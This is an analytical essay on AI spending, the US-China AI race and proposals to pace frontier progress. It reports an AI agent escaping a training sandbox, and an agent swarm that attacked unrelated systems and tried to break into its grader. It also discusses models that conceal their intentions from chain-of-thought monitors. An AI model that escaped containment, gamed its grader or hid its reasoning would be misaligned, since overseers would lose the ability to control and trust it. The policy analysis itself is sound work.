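Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after its capital spending. Over the year to September 2026, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Raising their capital spending from about $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion, more than four times their remaining free cash flow. *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (The News International, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the spring, for the first time in at least a decade. The shortfall grew from $5.9 billion that quarter to $9.1 billion in the summer. Meta also had a shortfall, of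 $2.1 billion, in the third quarter. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027.

Amazon is under the most pressure. Its free cash flow over 12 months was minus $42 billion, even though its operations brought in $168 billion, 29% more than a year earlier. Another 29% increase would bring that to $217 billion, slightly less than Amazon plans to spend in 2026, and the company has already said it will spend more in 2027. Jassy told analysts "We can fund this plan", but some of the money will have to come from savings or borrowing.

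Buying servers reduces a company's cash flow sooner than its profit, because accounting spreads the cost of a server over its useful life. If Alphabet spends 65% of a $200 billion budget on equipment that lasts six years, that spending will reduce its profit by about $22 billion in each of those years, whether or not anyone uses the equipment.

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, and they depended on AI delivering the profits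 investors expect.

Cloud companies partly own some of their customers. Microsoft owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and both have promised to buy its compute. It recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the spring. Alphabet's $568 billion backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. Such deals can make commercial sense, but if a lab failed, the same cloud company would lose a customer, part of its backlog and an investment.

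Higher interest rates alone would not stop the largest companies. One extra percentage point on $300 billion of bonds costs $3 billion a year, which is small compared with a $730 billion budget. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, says that because Alphabet now borrows regularly, its returns on AI have to stay ahead of rising borrowing costs. Higher rates are more dangerous for AI labs and smaller data centre operators, which depend on outside money to meet their commitments.

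Shareholders have started to object to the spending, among other things. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, the worst day in its history, and the company lost $500 billion in market value. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes the fall partly to slower growth in Google's search business. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its revenue and earnings missed forecasts, while Microsoft's rose about 4% after its cloud business grew faster than analysts had predicted. Investors seem willing to accept enormous spending as long as companies' other results are good.

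Even angry shareholders may not be able to stop the spending at Meta and Alphabet, because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of them at Alphabet. A low share price still makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Anthropic relies more on investors' goodwill and still has plenty of it. The Associated Press reported that the company's stock market listing in November raised about $81 billion, the most on record.

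For now, supply seems to limit the largest companies more than money does. Microsoft forecast capital spending of more than $50 billion for the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, mainly because other companies delivered capacity late. Shortages can also make spending figures misleading by raising prices. If component prices rose by 20%, for example, Microsoft's $170 billion would buy only what $142 billion bought before.

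Electricity and construction take the longest to expand. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) reports that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while new transmission lines in rich countries take four to eight. A company that decides today to double its capacity may therefore have to wait until the end of the decade for most of it, unless it finds a site with spare power or builds its own power plant. These delays probably do not make companies less eager to commit money, and may even encourage them to book chips and power before rivals do. That would help explain why Alphabet's purchase commitments are more than four times its 2026 budget.

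### Electricity and emissions

Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency. The agency expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. The share is higher in the United States, where Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put it at 4.4% in 2023 and projected 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

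Other people who use the same grid pay some of the cost. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have capacity available at times of peak demand. The price for the year from June 2025 was $270 per megawatt per day, up from $29 the year before. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centres, including planned ones, added $9.3 billion to the cost of that auction. That is about $140 for each person PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it. Higher prices may encourage companies to build power plants, which would eventually benefit other customers.

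The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres' electricity use caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year and expected this to reach 300 million by 2035 in its main scenario. Google reported in 2025 that its own emissions had risen 51% since 2019, although it had aimed to halve them by 2030.

In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide causes about $190 of damage. At that rate, 180 million tonnes a year causes about $34 billion of damage, or roughly 5% of the four companies' 2026 capital spending. The comparison is rough, because much of the electricity runs services unrelated to AI, while the data centres built since 2024 will add emissions for many years. It also leaves out local air pollution and higher electricity bills. Still, a carbon tax at that rate would probably slow the spending only slightly and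 do more to change where companies get their electricity.

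## The race between states

Companies pay for most AI compute, but governments influence which chips they can buy and how much care they must take. When two hostile governments do this while watching each other, the result starts to resemble an arms race in the older, military sense. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began working out equations for such races while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War.

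### How each side's arms feed the other's

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes the equations as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. Each country arms faster the more arms its rival has (the reaction rates k and l) and slower the more it has itself (the burdens a and b, which Richardson called fatigue). The grievances g and h represent hostility that would make each country arm even against an unarmed rival.

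Suppose both countries have a grievance of 10, a burden of 1 and a reaction rate of 0.8. Their spending stops changing when 0.8x − x + 10 = 0, so each settles at 50. If neither reacted to the other, each would spend only 10. Raising the reaction rate from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the settled level to 100, because the general answer is

x = g/(a − k)

and the denominator has halved. At 0.95 each spends 200. At 1 there is no settled level and spending rises without end.

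If one country reacts more strongly to its rival, both spend more. When only the first country's reaction rate rises to 0.9, its spending settles at 68 and its rival's at 64. Adding a third country can also destabilize spending that was stable between two. With a reaction rate of 0.6, two countries settle at 25 each, but if three countries all react to one another at that rate, each faces a combined pull of 1.2 against a burden of 1, and spending never settles.

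Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the military spending of Europe's two rival alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the equations predict when reaction outweighs burden. But Smith points out that spending can also grow this way because of pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both countries are responding to a third. Later researchers found little evidence of stable reaction rates in other rivalries. India and Pakistan appeared to be an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

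In AI it is even harder to tell whether a country is reacting to its rival or to pressures at home. Customer demand explains much of the American spending, so fast spending growth in both countries would not show that either government was responding to the other. Officials' statements and actions are better evidence.

### What Washington and Beijing are doing

American policy is openly competitive. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), a Lawfare essay by two law professors, quotes the plan's opening claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan calls for removing barriers to innovation, and President Trump had already rescinded an order by President Biden that required AI companies to report on safety. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further, saying that "the risks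 of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The idea of a race with China also has support among Democrats. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind in AI "will fall behind everywhere".

Chinese leaders use different language. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the official account of Xi Jinping's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The account doesn't mention a race. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". But a summit statement is a poor guide to what a government funds, and Chinese companies are certainly competing. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

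In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. (The White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, whatever its level of ability.)

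After the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

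In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also described the gap in chips. The best chip Chinese companies may buy is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. He said they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips, though he thought China was "probably many years behind". He has an obvious interest in showing that American controls work, but the compute budgets of Anthropic and its Chinese rivals also suggest a large gap. Chinese models are nonetheless only months behind, partly because of copying. China also has an advantage in electricity because it is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States.

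### What export controls do to a rival

New American restrictions on AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Chinese companies had been getting round earlier ones by renting computing time in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. Overseas data centres that supply them with a lot of compute must get American licences within 90 days or risk losing future chip shipments, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

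The stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The licence requirement for data centres does not cover the systems that recommend products or posts to users of online shops and social media.

The effect of such a rule depends on how capability grows with compute. If capability grows with the logarithm of compute, halving a rival's compute lowers its capability by the same amount whether it has a thousand chips or a million. At the earlier estimate of 15 points on the capability index per tenfold increase in compute, that amount is 4.5 points, or about four months of progress at the frontier. Removing nine-tenths of the compute lowers capability by 15 points, or about 13 months of progress. The rival still improves,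 but from a lower starting point. Slowing the growth of the rival's compute has a larger effect in the long run. If American compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese compute threefold, the capability gap would widen by 3.3 points every year.

Logarithmic returns also make each chip more valuable to the side that has fewer. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the rival has 10. If 10 units move from the leader to the rival, the leader loses 0.7 points and the rival gains 4.5. This is a good argument for keeping chips from a rival that is far behind. For the same reason, the rival will pay far more than the leader for an extra chip, so smuggling and remote rental become very profitable. The United States announced in early 2025 that it would replace Biden's rule on global chip sales, but did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted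 chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

Sometimes an export control only makes compute more expensive. A firm that earns v·ln(compute) still spends v in total, so if the price doubles, it buys half as much. Some of that money may go to Chinese chipmakers instead of Nvidia. Scarcity also gives Chinese labs a stronger reason to find methods that need less compute.

Richardson's equations show how controls can backfire. If both countries start at 50 and controls raise China's burden from 1 to 1.25, China settles at 30 and the United States, which has less to react to, at 34. But China may also see the controls as an attempt to keep it down. If they raise its grievance from 10 to more than 22.5, both countries end up above 50. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, and the few H200 orders could reflect either China's desire for self-sufficiency or its access to better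 chips through rented data centres.

American officials disagree about how far to go. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department normally writes such rules. Trump described the argument among his officials as between someone who "wants to be friendly with China" and someone who wants "a blowup".

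### From a better model to a stronger military

There is little public evidence on how much military advantage a country gets from having the best model. The advantage is probably most direct in cyberattack, because an army can use a model that finds software flaws without building new weapons. Bessent said that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models and that an American lead was the best defence. The head start that closed models give software makers supports the case for a lead, provided that the makers use the time to repair flaws.

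Better AI models take time to improve physical weapons because an army has to build them into equipment, test them and train people to use them. A country with slightly worse models could therefore gain more if it adopted them faster. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission. These drones presumably run models far smaller than the frontier ones, so they are weak evidence about the value of having the best models.

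Nuclear weapons limit what even a large lead in AI could achieve. Arbel and Tokson argue that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks and would be hard to disable by hacking. A state that thought its rival was about to disable its nuclear weapons might prefer to strike first. A lead that looks nearly decisive may therefore be more dangerous for the leading state than a modest one.

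### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

Countries in Richardson's model choose only how much to arm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors that can get ahead by being less careful. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and the team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

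A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
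| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the top row, a team that knows nothing and lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so it has no reason to lower its safety. A team that knows its own capability takes more risk when it is weak than when it is strong, so disaster becomes likely when both teams are weak.

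When everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the leader's margin, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can win only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can deter it only by choosing a safety level no higher than

s = Δ/e

With full enmity, a leader with a margin of 0.3 takes a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader with a margin of 1 or more can be perfectly safe. Publicity is dangerous because close rivals learn from it that they are close, and public rankings in AI have much the same effect.

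More information sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ of only 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when they know only their own capability, and 67% when they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can destroy the trust an agreement needs. Fudenberg and Koh reached the opposite conclusion about openness, because their firms can see a rival stop and respond by stopping too. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses once and cannot respond. Verifying an agreement could reveal both that a rival is close behind, which tempts a state to hurry, and that it has stopped, which makes it safer to slow down.

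### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Governments often assume that a country would be foolish to pause unless it could make its rival pause too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with a model in which two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead of the other. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build a superintelligence.

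Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. If both make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of an extra 0.15 of capability. With σ = 0.1 and two otherwise equally capable states, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The next table shows one state's average payoff in this case, using the paper's formula with W = 1 and C = 5.

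| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| State races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

In the world Roussel and colleagues call Trust, both states prefer a mutual pause, but neither wants to be the only one to stop. Each should therefore pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.

There are three other worlds. In Preemption, catastrophe seems so cheap compared with losing that both states race. In Safe Harmony, it seems so costly that both pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. The paper's thresholds put the worlds at these values of C, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

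| | States are level | One is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Subversion | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

The threshold for pausing alone is high because a lone pause reduces the risk of catastrophe only slightly. If one of two evenly matched states stops while the other races, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%. A mutual pause removes the whole risk, so the threshold value of C is much lower.

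Pausing becomes more attractive when losing matters less or the technology is less certain. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds for level states to 0.8 and 5.9. If W stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

Much therefore depends on how a government compares catastrophe with defeat. Vice President Vance has said that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Someone who thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction has a C close to zero and will want to race. Someone who thinks a country can recover from defeat but not from extinction could easily put C above 9.

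Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% by judgement, based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The surveys did not cover how much of that risk a pause would remove. In the model, a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe and the delay has no downside, and both assumptions favour pausing. The same number also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, although in reality a state might gain a lot of speed for little risk, or the reverse.

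The paper also argues that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would bring a stable pause closer. Its evidence includes the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in 2023, and Biden's executive order of the same year. Trump has since rescinded that order, so American policy has partly moved the other way, although he and Xi now discuss human control. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

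A one-shot game with two players leaves out most of what governments do. Real states can pause for six months, watch each other and start again. That makes cheating easier to punish, but it also creates a moment when each state would rather restart first. States can also slow down without stopping, which Roussel and colleagues suggest might suit some situations better than either choice in the model. A pause would probably be harder to sustain if more countries could build superintelligence.

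The model also ends when one state builds superintelligence, but the loser might go on to build a dangerous one of its own. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, although an American president faces an election every four years and the companies building the AI have their own reasons to hurry.

### Racing without being in a race

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that companies and countries are racing but doubts that speed serves even their own interests. She thinks people confuse these two questions. She compares the racers to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares them to cities that each rush to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers.

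In an earlier essay for Time, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them thinks about sprinting because someone less careful might sprint first. Everyone could reach the shore by walking, and if the ice is thin enough, walking is also in each person's own interest.

Whether Grace is right about AI depends on how much risk each additional racer adds. If a rival will probably cause a catastrophe anyway, stopping reduces the risk very little, as in the example of firms that build a system they would rather nobody built. If each racer adds a lot of risk, stopping is better even when others race. In Roussel's model, the dividing line for two evenly matched states is C = 8.9. Above it, a government that races is making a mistake by its own standards. Grace's distinction is useful even to people who put C lower, because leaders often wrongly treat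 the current race as proof that rivals would never agree to slow down.

Arbel and Tokson make a different argument against the idea of a race. The space race had a clear end in the Moon landing, but no level of AI settles the competition between two countries. The only lasting victory they can see is to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. They think anyone who wants this should say so openly.

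They also argue that moving ahead helps the follower, because a release such as o1 shows rivals what is possible even if the methods stay secret. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Espionage would spread the results even faster. Talk of a race can also create one, because it leads each country to treat the other's investment as a threat and invest more in response, which in Richardson's terms is a higher reaction rate.

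### The case for keeping a lead

A state can benefit from leading in AI even if no state ever wins the race permanently, because the balance of power between two states depends on what each can do at the time of a crisis. A country that is always six months behind in cyberattack, for example, is always exposed to attacks it cannot yet anticipate.

Leads in hardware also last longer than leads in ideas. Arbel and Tokson note that leaders in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades, whereas AI methods leak through papers and staff who change jobs. But frontier AI runs on those chips, so the American lead in compute may last much longer than the American lead in methods.

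If AI begins to improve itself, a lead of a few months could matter much more. At the recent rate of progress, a six-month lead is worth about 7 points on the capability index. If progress became four times as fast and the follower stayed six months behind, the lead would be worth 28. Arbel and Tokson reply that scaling laws show only logarithmic returns, but those laws describe what more compute does when methods stay the same, and self-improvement would change the methods. The better reply is that the available estimates put the industry below the threshold at which self-improvement would sustain itself, though not by a comfortable margin.

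A lead can also let a state be more cautious. In Armstrong's model, the larger the leader's margin, the more safely it can build. In Roussel's, a state ahead by 0.2 will pause even against a racing rival once C exceeds 1.4, while a state level with its rival needs a C of 8.9. This is probably the best argument for a lead, but it works only if the leader uses its margin for safety. The United States might not, given Hegseth's view that slowness is the greater risk.

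None of these arguments shows that the leader should build faster. Doubling its compute would put it about four months further ahead, at enormous cost. If methods improve threefold a year, better security that delayed copying by six months would leave the follower needing about 1.7 times as much compute for the same result, which is like losing two-fifths of the compute it has. Better security would probably cost far less than a second set of data centres, and it would be less likely to alarm the other side.

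## Proposals for agreed limits

Between September and December 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed ways for the AI industry to limit how fast AI becomes more capable so that safety work can keep up. They call this pacing. Both companies think a firm acting alone can do only part of this, but they disagree about what the limits should measure.

### The cost of stopping alone

In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed computing environment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company says it did so "at a real competitive cost" and argues that careful labs will fall behind unless everyone follows the same rules.

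How much a company loses by pausing alone depends on how close its rivals are. In May 2026 the leading company was little more than two months ahead of the next, so it would have lost first place if it had stopped for three months while its rivals carried on. In the contest model, too, a firm loses money if it cuts its spending alone, but both firms gain if they cut together.

A firm that pauses alone also improves safety only slightly, because it removes only the danger from its own systems. The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues gives the same result for a state that pauses alone.

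In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he does not think greatly accelerating such research is the right choice for the field as a whole. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but he wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

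Pachocki sees one strong argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. People will need powerful AI that they can trust to protect computer systems against other AI. A careful company that stops alone gives up its part in that defence while less careful companies keep going. But he warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

Companies sometimes have a selfish reason to pause. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox can damage its developer first, and customers and regulators will know whom to blame. OpenAI's pause therefore shows that a company will stop for a fault it has seen in its own systems, but it is weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger that every lab shares.

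### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks slowing down made little sense when people first suggested it in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a serious way, so safety researchers would have had little to study. Amodei (2026) compares studying those earlier models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He regards current models as a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

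Amodei had been moving toward this position for some months. In a June essay on policy, he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws had made AI a matter of "global and national strategic consequence". By September he had given two reasons for wanting to slow the whole industry.

Amodei says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The public evidence for this is weaker than his wording suggests. Available estimates put AI's contribution to research below the level at which progress would keep accelerating by itself, although Amodei sees internal Anthropic data that outsiders do not.

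Amodei's other reason is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to break into the program that was grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

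This second argument requires only that capability is growing faster than developers' ability to control what their agents do, not that AI research is accelerating. Pachocki agrees that capability is outpacing control. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

The plan itself has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order:

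1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to judge the training process as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as the difficulty of verifying them allows.

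Anthropic has committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else, and wants governments to require it of other companies. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its staff. Embedded evaluators would not themselves slow anything down, so a company can accept them even if its rivals do not. They are useful mainly because they make other promises believable and let rivals see quickly when one of them stops, which Fudenberg and Koh found to be very important.

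In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, rivals that learn how close they are to each other take more risks. Evaluators might also avoid this problem by confirming that a company has stayed within a limit without revealing how near the limit it is or what methods it uses. But a company can withdraw access from evaluators it has invited, so they would be more useful if the law required companies to give them access.

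Amodei hopes that pacing would gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Gan's model of three labs, a common rule justifies each month of delay if it lowers the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, so a two-year delay would have to lower it by about six points. By that standard, someone who puts the total risk at 5% should refuse a two-year delay even if it would eliminate the risk, while someone who puts it at 25% should accept if research during the delay would remove a quarter of it.

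### Pachocki's limit on loss

Amodei's September plan did not specify how to measure progress. On 22 November Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss. Developers would agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and would not go beyond them until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. As Kaplan describes the idea, each lab could adopt the common limits individually.

Loss has practical advantages as a measure. It gives one number for models of very different sizes, and it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. It also applies no matter how much of the research AI systems have done. A developer can predict it from smaller runs before starting a large one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and so could know in advance whether a planned model would exceed the limit. Kaplan, who objects to relying on loss alone, still calls it "an excellent research tool".

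*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At that level, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one half. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, and OpenAI's unreleased model is almost halfway from that figure to 0.70.

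Loss would reach 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra at the rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain measured from February 2026, but it would take nearly three years at the earlier, slower rate. If loss fell steeply in 2026 because OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, reaching 0.70 could take well over five months.

Nobody can tell from a loss figure what a model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as pointing out that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A dangerous ability could therefore appear before the agreed limit is reached, which is a reason to set the limit cautiously. The limit can still be useful, just as a speed limit on a road is useful even though nobody can say at what speed a particular driver will crash.

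To go beyond the limit, developers would have to reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring and avoids rewarding or punishing the written reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide its intentions there.

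In his September essay, Pachocki explained why the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them solve harder problems without writing anything down. The choice of loss therefore has some justification, because lower loss directly weakens the safety method that OpenAI depends on most.

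Pachocki's proposal leaves much open. He describes a range in which he expects new abilities but doesn't propose it as the first limit. He doesn't name the other measurements, and a "successor" to chain-of-thought monitoring could mean anything from a promising experiment to a method that works on every model. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks nobody has a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find one soon. If he is right, an honest test would turn the first limit into a long stop, and companies would be under great pressure to accept a weaker test.

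Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Passing each threshold would require showing that the safeguards are sufficient. Constantin reports that they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of humanity's future. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should eventually exceed human intelligence.

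Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That fairly describes what their essay would require OpenAI to do immediately. But they have publicly accepted that a company should have to prove its safeguards before going further, and critics can hold them to that.

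### Kaplan's objections

Companies would have to agree on how to measure loss before they could share a limit on it. Loss is an average per token, and Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same text and each has a total loss of 1,200. If one splits the text into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60, so the second looks much closer to the limit.

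Dividing by characters instead gives both models 0.20. When Davidmanheim complained about this, OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. The choice of test text also matters, because models that do equally well on one company's code may differ on another's. All companies would need to use the same hidden text, or each would need its own limit.

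凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site, sets out three of Kaplan's objections. The first is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's test would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

His second objection is that developers could easily change how they train a model to raise its measured loss without making it any weaker in practice. For example, a developer might keep some kinds of code out of pretraining and add them in a later stage. Davidmanheim concedes that deliberate sabotage would be trivial but thinks most other measures are even easier to cheat on. Embedded evaluators would probably notice a strange gap in the training data, but an outsider who saw only the final loss would not.

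Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning (RL), which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection worries me most because rivalry would make the problem worse. Companies would have just as much to gain from having the best model, so they would move their money to whatever methods the agreement still allowed.

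Ivanov estimates that, among open-weight models with the same loss, capability improved 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the same were true of closed models, a limit that froze loss would cut progress on the capability index from about 14 points a year to about 7. That is doubtful, because open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, which the leading developers cannot do to the same extent, while the leading developers have more compute to spend on reinforcement learning.

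Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to his main concern. He writes that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But the speedup is very hard to measure, as the conflicting estimates for Anthropic's own engineers show, so an agreement that depended on it would leave companies a lot of room to argue.

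### Compute, loss, capability or speed

Every proposed limit leaves developers some way to keep improving their models, and each needs a different sort of inspection.

| Limit on | What it leaves free | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in one training run | Better methods, experiments, many smaller runs | Records of large runs |
| All research compute | Better methods | Counts of chips, data centre audits, records of what chips do |
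| Loss | Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning | Tests on hidden text, with access to the pretrained model |
| Capability of finished models | Skills that the tests miss, methods kept for later | Tests by outsiders, with checks for deliberate failure |
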